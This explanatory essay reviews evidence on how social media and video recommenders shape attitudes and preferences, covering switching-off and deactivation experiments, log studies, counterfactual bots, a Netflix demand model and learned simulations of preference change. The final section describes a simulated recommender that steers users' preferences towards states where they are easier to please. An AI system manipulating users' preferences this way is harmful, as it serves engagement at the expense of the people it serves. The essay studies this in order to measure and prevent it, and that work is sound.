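To explain the asymmetry, the team examined what the two feeds contained and what users did in response. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting. In the algorithmic feed, posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often. Part of the difference between the feeds was popularity, since posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments.

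The algorithmic feed also shows posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. Among participants whose following lists the team could collect, switching the algorithmic feed on raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. The effect was largest for accounts of conservative political activists and absent for liberal accounts. Switching the feed off had no significant effect on whom people followed, so people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there.

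The extension recorded both feeds for each participant, so the team could also check how the new follows changed the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The two groups' chronological feeds showed no such difference in a survey taken before anyone switched. This is good evidence that a chronological feed can keep some of the recommender's effects after the recommender is off, though it comes from the few hundred participants who ran the extension.

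This kind of carry-over can come from the accounts a user follows, without a lasting change in the person. Suppose two users switch off the recommender after a year, and neither one's attitudes move. One would keep her new convictions whatever she read, while the other would drift back to her old views within a month if she stopped seeing the activists she now follows. A switching-off experiment gives the same null result for both. To tell them apart, a researcher could restore some users' original following lists when the recommender is switched off and leave other users' lists alone. If attitudes moved back only among users whose lists were restored, the carry-over came from the lists.

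Models of a chronological feed have the same problem. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates such a feed by letting users see only the prominent accounts they have already retweeted. Engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over those accounts. This is a reasonable approximation of the days after a switch, but a poor one for a user who never had the recommender, because she would have followed different accounts.

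Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation of the asymmetry. They randomised the feeds people used during the study, but people had chosen their earlier feeds themselves, and choosing the chronological feed took some effort because it wasn't the default. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, more educated, more often white and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the team reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but the groups may still differ in unmeasured ways. For example, someone who wants control over what she reads might both choose a chronological feed and react strongly to losing that control to an algorithm.

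Some people in the chronological group had probably used the default algorithmic feed before turning it off, and they may still have followed accounts they found through it. For them, $h = 0$ describes only their recent history, and their attitudes at the start could already have included some carry-over. If so, the 0.12 is the effect of returning to the algorithm, and a first encounter might have had a larger effect.

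Even allowing for both problems, switching a recommender off does not show what users would have been like if they had never had it. For that, we would have to assume that the second bracket in the formula is zero, but the following lists are direct evidence that some effects of exposure persist.

### Rereading the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

Before the X experiment, the best-known result on feeds and attitudes was a null one. It came from one of several experiments that Meta and outside academics worked on together around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random part of their sample from the default algorithms to chronological feeds. The sample contained about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People on the chronological feeds spent much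 less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Over three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

This switching-off experiment estimated that users' attitudes would hardly move back if they lost the algorithm after years of using it. The induced shift could still be large if most of it was carry-over. The recommender may have helped Facebook users find their friends, groups and pages, and a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from all of these.

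Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this mechanism helps explain the null result at Meta. That may be true for some attitudes, but it explains the result for affective polarization less well, because even switching the algorithmic feed on left affective polarization unchanged on X. A simpler explanation for both results is that a few weeks with either feed do little to change people's feelings about the parties. Guess and colleagues could therefore have found no effect on affective polarization even among users who had never seen an algorithmic feed.

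Participants in the chronological condition were also still exposed to recommendations. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people switched to the chronological feed spent about 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more hours on YouTube over the study period, and both services have their own recommenders. Participants' friends also still had the algorithmic feed and shared what it showed them, which is a form of interference.

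The meaning of a null result also depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. Cunningham (2023) points out that the Meta experiments had 95% intervals of about ±0.03 standard deviations for affective polarization, which is precise by the standards of the field. But affective polarization in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as a year of national change. Participants also answered the questions after an average of about a month and a half of treatment, not the full three months.

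Cunningham roughly guesses that social media's total effect on polarization would be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because they change one person's feed, slightly and briefly, and leave everyone else's alone. He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarization. That growth began two decades before social media did, was fastest until 2012 among the people least likely to be online, and has not appeared consistently in other countries. He objects to treating the experiments as proof of no effect, and thinks other kinds of evidence are more informative.

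*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which compares the algorithmic and chronological timelines on X, similarly found that the intervention changed the content people saw quickly and substantially, while their self-reported perceptions and attitudes stayed largely the same. The paper takes this to suggest that attitudes are resilient to changes in the feed. For users with long histories on the algorithmic timeline, however, the same result could also come from carry-over, the lasting effect of that earlier exposure.

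### When the algorithm changes during the study

A switching-off experiment keeps its control group on the existing algorithm, so that algorithm needs to stay the same. Facebook's algorithm changed during one such experiment in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. The published report of the experiment had not mentioned these changes.

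Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues checked this against a separate Meta dataset of how often users saw links to news sites. From election day on 3 November until early March, the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues' experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so more than half of it fell in this period.

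If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 78% of the chronological feed's (0.591 / 0.76) instead of 59.1%. The algorithm would still have done better, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

The calculation is crude. The changes were not in place for the first 40 days of the experiment, so the 22% figure makes the ordinary algorithm look worse than it was. But election misinformation may have surged, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% figure suggests. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites by their record of factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted any post by users with two or more reports against them.

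The dispute is about what people saw, and its bearing on their attitudes is less certain. If Meta made the algorithmic feed unusually calm for the election, the experiment may have understated what the normal algorithm does, because the control group saw the calmer feed. We don't know by how much, because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the changes. Researchers register their plans before a trial to stop themselves from adjusting the analysis afterwards, but as Bagchi and colleagues note, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues list the same risk as a limit of their own study, since X could have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anyone.

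### Twitter's group without the algorithm

Twitter had something close to the first design in the table. Years after 2016, the 1% of users it had kept on the chronological timeline still included nearly two million daily active accounts. These users had years of history without the algorithm, which switching it off can't recreate.

Huszár and colleagues used the group to study which posts reached people, not what those people came to think or want. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that in six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm increased the reach of the mainstream political right more than that of the mainstream left. A survey of attitudes and tastes in both groups would have come much closer to estimating $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$ than any experiment lasting a few weeks.

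Interference would have affected even that survey, and some of the people who most disliked their feed had presumably left before anyone could ask them. But a platform that kept even 1% of new users off its recommender and surveyed them once a year would collect evidence that outsiders can't get any other way.

### Changing one ingredient

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it brought more political content and less incivility. If more political content raises hostility and less incivility lowers it, the combined effect could be near zero even though both matter. Re-ranking experiments avoid this problem by leaving the recommender on and changing only how one kind of post is ranked. Their comparison group still uses the ordinary recommender, so they show how that kind of post affects people, but not what people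 would be like without a recommender.

In another of the Meta experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues reduced 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

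Piccardi and colleagues got a different result by targeting hostility instead of agreement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that looked for posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and reordered people's X feeds as they scrolled. In the summer of 2024, 727 people completed an experiment in which they saw either fewer such posts or their usual feed, and 529 completed another in which they saw either more or their usual feed. After ten days, people who had seen less hostility felt warmer towards the other party, and people who had seen more felt colder. According to The Decoder, the team said the shift was about as large as three years of change in the US. The national figures that Cunningham cites rose from about 25 to 50 points in 42 years,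 so three years of change is a little under 2 points on a 100-point scale.

This result is compatible with that of Guess and colleagues, although one expert, writing for Science Media Centre Spain, reads it as a direct challenge. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole algorithm with a chronological feed and didn't control how much hostility it contained, while Piccardi and colleagues deliberately moved hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also selected participants whose feeds were at least 5% political and asked them to use X every day in a web browser. The effect in such people should be larger than in the average Facebook user. Their final survey came the day after the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the change outlasted the treatment.

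That limit applies even more to reactions measured post by post. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users reported how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other. Compared with posts from a chronological timeline, posts picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such reactions add up to lasting changes in attitude.

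Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations have also found limited effects on policy opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people received either politically slanted or balanced recommendations. The slanted ones imitated a "filter bubble", in which every video matches the viewer's opinions, or a "rabbit hole", in which the videos become steadily more extreme. The results make it less likely that a short run of one-sided videos converts many people, but the exposure was brief, and the experiments compared slanted recommendations with balanced ones rather than with no recommender.

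In a later trial, Brady and colleagues built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an engagement-based feed that imitates those of large platforms, a chronological feed as the control, and a feed that gives less weight to politically extreme users. The team wrote the engagement algorithm themselves, so participants had no history with it, although most had surely used similar ones elsewhere.

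The engagement-based feed carried more moralised, emotional and toxic political content. Brady and colleagues argue that this distorts users' picture of how other people talk about politics and how hostile the two sides are to each other. These are beliefs about other people, and someone could hold them without wanting more outrage herself. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the third feed reduced the contentious content without spoiling people's experience of the platform. So for this outcome at least, the researchers could reduce what they were worried about while still using a recommender.

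### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments remove the recommender along with everything else on the platform. In the best-known one, Allcott and co-authors paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Many later papers cite it for the finding that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues see this as support for their proposed mechanism, in which the accounts a user follows keep her attitudes in place. If that is right, leaving the platform should have effects that switching off the algorithm doesn't, because someone who deactivates loses those accounts as well as the algorithm.

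The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Cunningham found that much of the effect on the polarization measure came from one item, which asked how often in the past four weeks people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who were off Facebook unsurprisingly answered this differently. Without that item, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The study's two measures of affective polarization showed no significant effect.

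A larger experiment paid some of its 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues cite its estimate that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump. That would fit their own results on X, but the estimate missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a replication during the 2022 French presidential election, supports two other findings of the 2018 study, that people who leave Facebook know less about the news and feel somewhat better.

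After the 2018 experiment ended, participants who had spent four weeks off Facebook used it less and wanted less money to give it up again. Aridor (2022) found something similar when he blocked Instagram or YouTube on people's phones. Those who had lost Instagram used it less after the block than before it. Those who had lost YouTube installed other apps during the block and kept spending more time on them after it ended.

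These are also carry-over effects, in this case from time away from Facebook. The habit may have weakened, people may have learned that their evenings were pleasant without Facebook, without their tastes changing, or their tastes may have changed. In any case, the price a person puts on a platform depends partly on whether she has been using it, so asking current users what it is worth to them doesn't remove the platform's influence from the answer.

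Carry-over in either direction also rules out comparing each user with herself by giving her the recommender for one month and a chronological feed the next. She would begin the second month with the accounts, habits and expectations she had formed in the first. If a month with the recommender raised her interest in some topic by 10 points, and 8 of those points lasted through the chronological month, the comparison would show an effect of 2. Running the months in the opposite order would show the full 10. Averaging the two orders would give 6, which is neither the initial 10-point increase nor the 8 points that lasted.

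## Estimating counterfactual behaviour from logs and automated accounts

Researchers can estimate what people would have clicked or watched under different recommendations without assigning anyone to a feed, but this usually doesn't show what people would have wanted. The guitarist from earlier now watches live chess every evening. If the site removed its recommendations tonight, he would search for live chess and watch the same stream. In that sense the recommender causes none of tonight's viewing, although without the past year of recommendations he would still be playing the guitar.

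Let $c(u,s)$ be what a person with preferences $u$ consumes when choosing from slates $s$, with subscript 1 for the recommender and 0 for the alternative. Studies of logs mostly aim at

$$c(u_1,s_1) - c(u_1,s_0),$$

the difference that other slates would make to the person as he is now. The second term is his counterfactual consumption. His counterfactual preferences are $u_0$, which appears nowhere in the formula, and the induced shift is $u_1 - u_0$. For the guitarist, the difference in consumption is zero and the induced shift is large. The reverse can also happen, since consumption depends on the slate as well as on taste.

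### Surges of traffic on Amazon

Amazon's product pages list other products under the heading "Customers who bought this also bought". A shopper looking at winter gloves may click on a hat listed there. If she would have searched for a hat anyway, counting her click as an effect of the recommender overstates that effect. Such cases are probably common, because Amazon builds the list from things the same people buy. To address this problem, *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses days when interest in one product jumped while interest in the products listed beside it did not.

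The researchers used nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. Amazon's web addresses contain a code for how a visitor reached the page, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, which come from searching or ordinary browsing.

They began by finding surges. A product had a surge if at least ten different people visited its page in a day and the page's traffic was at least five times each of its daily median, the previous day's traffic and the previous week's daily average. They found 4,774 surges, on 4,126 products.

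A surge alone is weak evidence, because whatever caused it may also have raised interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, for example, some viewers probably became curious about his older books too, and would have looked for them without any recommendation. The team therefore checked direct visits to each recommended product during the week before the surge and on the day of the surge. They kept a surge only if these visits varied by no more than 30% of its size, which left 4,314 surges.

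Finally, they divided the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits to the page. In an invented example, a page's daily visits jump from 100 to 600, and clicks on its recommendations rise from 12 to 27. The 500 extra visitors made 15 extra clicks, so recommendations cause clicks on 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day. The other nine people would have reached the recommended product some other way.

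The real estimates have the same proportions. The causal click rate was about 3%, and only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal, so at least 75% would probably have happened without the recommendations. Recommendations of all kinds accounted for roughly 30% of visits to product pages, which implies that they caused about 8% of the traffic. This is close to the 5–9% increase in page views per user that recommendations produced in a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which Sharma and colleagues cite.

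The main assumption is that flat direct traffic to a product means flat demand for it. In *Split-door criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) make this assumption more precise and do not require a surge in traffic. They search the same logs for 15-day periods in which visits to one product are statistically independent of direct visits to a product recommended beside it. In more than 7,000 such cases, the causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from simply counting clicks across all pairs. Depending on the product category, 50–80% of the clicks would have happened without the recommendation.

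The method works only if anything that leads people both to visit the first page and to click through to the second also affects direct visits to the second. The team calls this assumption connectedness, and it can't be tested with logs because the causes are unobserved. It is plausible on Amazon, where a shopper who wants a hat can easily search for one, but much less plausible for short videos. Someone in the mood for silly clips opens the app and watches what comes up, but rarely searches for a particular clip. Her mood would raise recommended views without changing direct views, and the method would attribute all of the recommended views to the recommender.

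The surge estimate also applies only to people who visit during surges. They were more interested than usual in the kind of product they were visiting, and e-books were over-represented. The demand check tends to select recommended products that few people want, which could make the causal rate too low. But the team argues that removing every recommendation from the site would make people search harder, so the recommender as a whole may cause even less traffic than estimated.

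Even if the 75% is exactly right, "anyway" only means that the visit would have happened if the link had been missing that day. The visitors would still have had whatever tastes they had formed over years of using Amazon. A shopper who came to love a brand through recommendations and would now search for it by name is counted in the 75%. The figure therefore puts no upper limit on how far recommendations have shifted preferences.

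### Bots that copy a real user

To study a recommender from outside, researchers often set up automated accounts, or bots, and record what the platform shows them. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) did this on YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each bot opened a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four. This shows what the recommender plays for a viewer who never chooses anything, but the study has no real viewers to compare the bots with.

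Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added that comparison. They drew sequences of 120 watched YouTube videos from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. The main experiment used 125 sequences, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right news. Heavy far-right viewing was rare, so the team took every sequence from the two groups with the heaviest far-right viewing.

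For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same record for all of them. One bot then carried on with the 60 videos the person had actually watched next. The other three ignored the person and followed fixed rules:

- play the first video in the sidebar (the "up next" video)
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

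The team ran this up to three times per sequence and scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and videos scoring above 0.16 count as far right.

The rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real users. The team estimated the gap with a regression that accounted for the first 60 videos the bots watched. The baseline gap was 0.029 for up next, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them would widen it by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Centrist users showed little difference from their bots. The gap did not change over the second 60 videos, which is evidence against a steady move towards extreme content. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar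 results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. This doesn't follow, because the real user's path doesn't show what she would have watched without a recommender. She was using YouTube with its recommendations, and may have found many of her 120 videos through them. The bot's path doesn't show it either, since it removes her choices but keeps the recommender.

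In an invented example, two users each watch videos with an average score of 0.20, and a bot with either user's history watches videos that average 0.12.

| | Real path | Bot's path | Path without a recommender (unobserved) | Real path minus bot's | Recommender's effect on her viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| User B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 | +0.08 | −0.08 |

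User A always picks the angriest of the 30 videos in her sidebar. The sidebar is mild on average, but she would never have found the angry videos without it. User B comes to YouTube from far-right websites, and the recommender leads her to watch something milder. The bot experiment gives the same gap of 0.08 for both, although the recommender made A's viewing more partisan and B's less. Earlier studies found that people who watch radical videos on YouTube also tend to read similar material elsewhere, so there are probably many users like B, but the experiment can't show how many are like A.

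A bot also has no preferences to shift. After 60 far-right videos it still follows its rule of clicking "up next", whereas a person might have begun to look for more of the same. The stable gap shows that the recommender doesn't escalate for a viewer whose behaviour is fixed, but not how viewers' behaviour would change.

In the study, for example, real users who watched several far-right videos in a short period went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots did. The team interprets such a burst as a sign that the user's preferences had changed, since the recommender had not suddenly started to offer more extreme videos. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what changed them. If a recommended video set off the burst and the burst gave the user a taste for such videos, the recommender caused the change, but the analysis still counts the result as the user's own preference.

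In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a centrist user watched. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, however long the earlier history, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. This measures how long the earlier viewing in YouTube's records keeps affecting its recommendations. A person who has changed her mind can expect the sidebar to adjust fairly quickly, but the experiment doesn't measure how long the videos would keep affecting her.

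The bots' results can support the claim that following YouTube's recommendations led to milder videos than real users watched. This is narrower than the headline of the University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the study, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*. The YouTube-style experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* could study attitudes, which the bots could not, because real people took part. The bots' results are also limited to desktop viewing and to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected what YouTube recommended.

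Other audits use different baselines. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares what TikTok showed the study's bots with what would be expected if recommendations depended only on engagement measures such as likes and shares. Earlier recommendations helped produce that engagement, so this baseline has the same weakness as a popularity ranking.

Bot studies can also be hard to repeat. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), results from such audits reproduce poorly and soon go out of date. TikTok banned five of that study's bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the audit could not go ahead. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) criticises earlier bots for either not engaging with content or doing so unrealistically,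 and proposes AI agents instead. An agent may well choose more like a person, but if its choices changed after a month of clips, researchers would still have to show that people's choices change in the same way.

### A demand model at Netflix

A platform has better data than either toolbar logs or bots, because it records what it showed each user as well as what she watched. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used such data for about two million American Netflix users over 35 days in early 2025. They fitted a demand model that predicts which of about 7,000 titles, if any, each user will watch on a given day.

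The model is a version of the logit choice model. Slightly simplified, the value of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}\cdot B_j + \beta_j C_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

The model learns $B_j$, a list of the title's features, from viewing patterns. It computes $A_{it}$, how much the user cares about each feature, from what she has watched. $C_{ijt}$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to her that day and 0 if not, so $\beta_j$ is the bonus a title gets for being recommended. The full model has separate bonuses for different parts of the homepage. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, is random variation.

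Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to enjoy them, so it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing taste. The team compares cases in which the recommender had the same information and treats the remaining differences in what it showed as random. Some of these differences are random, because Netflix deliberately varies its recommendations to learn from the responses.

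Once the team had separated the bonus from the taste, they could replace the recommended titles in the model and recalculate what people would watch. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a simpler way of personalising | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
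| Random titles | −16% |

Matrix factorisation, which Netflix relied on about ten years earlier, predicts a user's tastes from patterns shared across many users. Viewing would also be concentrated on far fewer titles under that method or a popularity ranking. None of the replacements represents Netflix without recommendations, because each user still gets the same number of them and the row for unfinished programmes is unchanged.

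Netflix employed or paid everyone on the team, and outsiders can't easily check its model's assumptions, so a test against an experiment is valuable. The team randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of certain others. When people see a title less often, some of those who would have watched it choose something else and some watch nothing. The share that goes to each alternative is called a diversion ratio. The team fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict these ratios. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratios measured in the experiment.

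This is good evidence that the model captures how people substitute one title for another, but the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. The 16% estimate is for a switch to entirely random titles, which is a much larger change, so it is more of an extrapolation than the correlation might suggest.

A Netflix user is much more likely to watch a title recommended to her than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. By the model's estimate, about 51% of this difference arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 7% is the boost that a recommendation would give an average user, and 42% is the extra boost it gives the people Netflix picks. The 51% reflects existing interest, like that of the Amazon shoppers who would have found the hat anyway, though the two studies' percentages measure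 different things.

### From consumption to preference

| Method | Data needed | Comparison condition | Outcome | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic surges on Amazon | Logs that separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits | The same page without the recommendation | Visits to product pages | Flat direct traffic means flat demand |
| Counterfactual bots on YouTube | Real viewing histories, and accounts that can replay them | The real user's own path, compared with recommendations alone | Partisanship of the videos watched | The real path reflects the user's own preferences |
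| Demand model at Netflix | What each user saw and watched, with some random variation | Random, popular or more simply personalised titles | Chance of watching anything that day | Tastes stay the same when the recommendations change |

The Netflix model comes closest to measuring preferences, because $A_{it}$ is an estimate of what a user likes. But the simulations replace only the recommended titles and keep $A_{it}$ fixed, although the model computes it from a history that built up under Netflix's own recommender. Keeping it fixed is reasonable for the first few days after a switch, when tastes have not yet changed, but doubtful for someone who has had random titles for a year. Zielnicki and colleagues point to a similar problem with trust. Their bonus reflects how much people trust the current recommendations, which would probably fall if the recommendations got worse, so the true losses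 may be larger.

One could try to relax the assumption by using the model to simulate what the user watches under random titles, adding it to her history, recomputing $A_{it}$ and repeating for a year. But the model learns from which titles people tend to watch after others. If people who watch a film about sport go on to watch more sport, the film may have given them the taste, or they may already have had it. Zielnicki and colleagues say that separating these explanations is not their main interest, and the distinction hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's viewing.

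When estimating an induced shift, we can mistake a change in what a user is shown for a change in her preferences. For example, a lifelong football fan might be shown random titles in the simulation and so watch little sport. As sport drops out of her simulated history, the model will infer that she cares less about it, and we would report a large shift even though her taste never changed. Learned models of preference change risk the same error, and they are hard to check against a log in which hardly any users have been shown random titles for a year.

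## Simulating the history a user did not have

A researcher can't rerun the guitarist's year with a different feed, but could simulate it using a model of how feeds change people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to learn such a model from ordinary records of the slates users were shown and the choices they made. They tested it on simulated users because only in simulation could they compare its estimates with the truth.

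### Rerunning a user's record

The method starts from a hidden state $z_t$, which contains the user's preferences $u_t$ and anything else about her that affects her later behavior, such as her mood or what she expects the feed to show her. Each slate $s_t$ can change the state, according to probabilities $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$ that nobody knows in advance. A policy picks each slate based on the record so far, so two policies can lead the same person through very different sequences of states.

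Carroll and colleagues use the logit choice model to link preferences to choices. Earlier simulations also assumed how slates change people's preferences, whereas this method tries to learn that from data. Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model too, but the standard algorithm for learning both requires preferences to change in a simple linear way and the number of hidden features to be known. They expect neither condition to hold for real people.

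They then train a neural network. It takes a user's slates and choices up to time $t$ and returns a probability for each set of preferences she might have next. The choice model turns these into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

The log contains her actual pick, so the network can be trained to predict it. The training data doesn't include her preferences. The network's estimate of them is whatever best predicts her choices when passed through the assumed choice rule.

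This network is enough to forecast a user's preferences under a new policy. The researcher takes the user's record, draws a slate from the new policy, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the record and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the preferences we should expect some months from now. But the forecast starts from the user as she is today, already influenced by the old policy.

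To simulate a user from her first day, Carroll and colleagues train a second network to estimate her initial preferences from what she did later. Someone who clicked on jazz the first time it appeared probably liked it when she arrived, while someone who ignored 50 jazz tracks before clicking on one probably didn't. A third network takes this estimate as an extra input and learns to reproduce the user's actual record. The researcher can then run this network forward from day one with slates from another policy.

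If we knew exactly how states change, we could do the whole calculation with one formula. With $\pi$ for the policy she had and $\pi'$ for the alternative,

$$P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid s_{0:T}^{\pi}, x_{0:T}^{\pi}) = \sum_{z_0} P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid z_0)\, P(z_0 \mid s_{0:T}^{\pi}, x_{0:T}^{\pi}).$$

The last factor is the probability of each starting state given her record. The factor before it is the probability that someone with that starting state would have reached a given end state under the alternative. Suppose a user arrived either keen on outrage clips or indifferent to them, and her record makes it 70% likely that she was indifferent. Suppose also that after a year with a chronological feed, 60% of people who start keen and 20% of people who start indifferent would be keen. Her chance of being keen without the recommender is then $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32$.

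The networks only approximate this sum, because the second one passes on an estimate of her initial preferences, not her whole initial state. Two people may start with the same preferences even though one is much easier to influence. Their records might reveal this difference, but the third network does not receive that information.

### An average over people who started like her

The formula uses a user's record only to infer her initial state, $z_0$. It then simulates her year from $P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid z_0)$ with new random events, even if the record shows quite clearly what happened to her in the real year.

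Suppose a feed has no effect on interest in chess, and half of new users happen to make a friend who gets them hooked on it. Everyone starts with an interest of 0, and those who make such a friend end the year at 1.

| User | Interest now | Simulated interest with another feed | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the friend | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Did not | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

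The estimated shifts correctly average to zero, but both individual estimates are wrong because the simulation gives each user a fresh 50% chance of meeting the friend. A strict individual counterfactual would keep everything in her year that the feed did not cause, including the friend. That would require separating luck from the feed's influence in each person's record, which this method does not do.

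Carroll and colleagues pose the question about a specific user, but the answer is an average over people who probably started with the same preferences. This average is more specific than the one from an experiment, and it is enough for a platform that wants to know how a policy affects a million people, but it doesn't show how the app affected that particular user.

Their experiments did not test the full procedure either. They wanted each user's preferences under random slates, and in their simulation a random slate has the same mix of items whatever the user does. The network could therefore estimate those preferences directly, without simulating any choices. Estimating a user's preferences under a different recommender that reacts to her clicks would require the full procedure.

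### A distance between shifts

To judge a policy, Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences it induces with "safe" ones, which they trust not to be especially alarming. They use two kinds of safe preferences: the user's initial preferences and her preferences under random slates. If $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item she picks at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $u^\top x$ is the value that preferences $u$ give to item $x$, the distance is

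$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This is how much more she values her picks than she would have valued the same picks with the safe preferences. If she picks an outrage clip that is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.1 with the safe preferences, that step adds 0.7.

$D$ covers only the items a user picks. If a feed destroyed the guitarist's love of the guitar and then showed him nothing but chess, $D$ would include his new liking for chess but not his lost love of the guitar. $D$ can also be negative, when a user's picks would have suited her safe preferences better than they suit her present ones, so it is not a distance in the usual mathematical sense. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace it.

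### What the learned model missed

In the simulated test, items and preferences are directions on a circle, so an item's value to a user depends only on the angle between them. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees. At each step, they tend to move towards preferences that would give them more engagement with the feed they expect. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and even more so near 270, which makes them easier to please at those points. With random slates, users' preferences mostly drifted towards 80 degrees, while the long-horizon policy pushed them to 270. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this setup so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender, and that it may not do so on every real platform.

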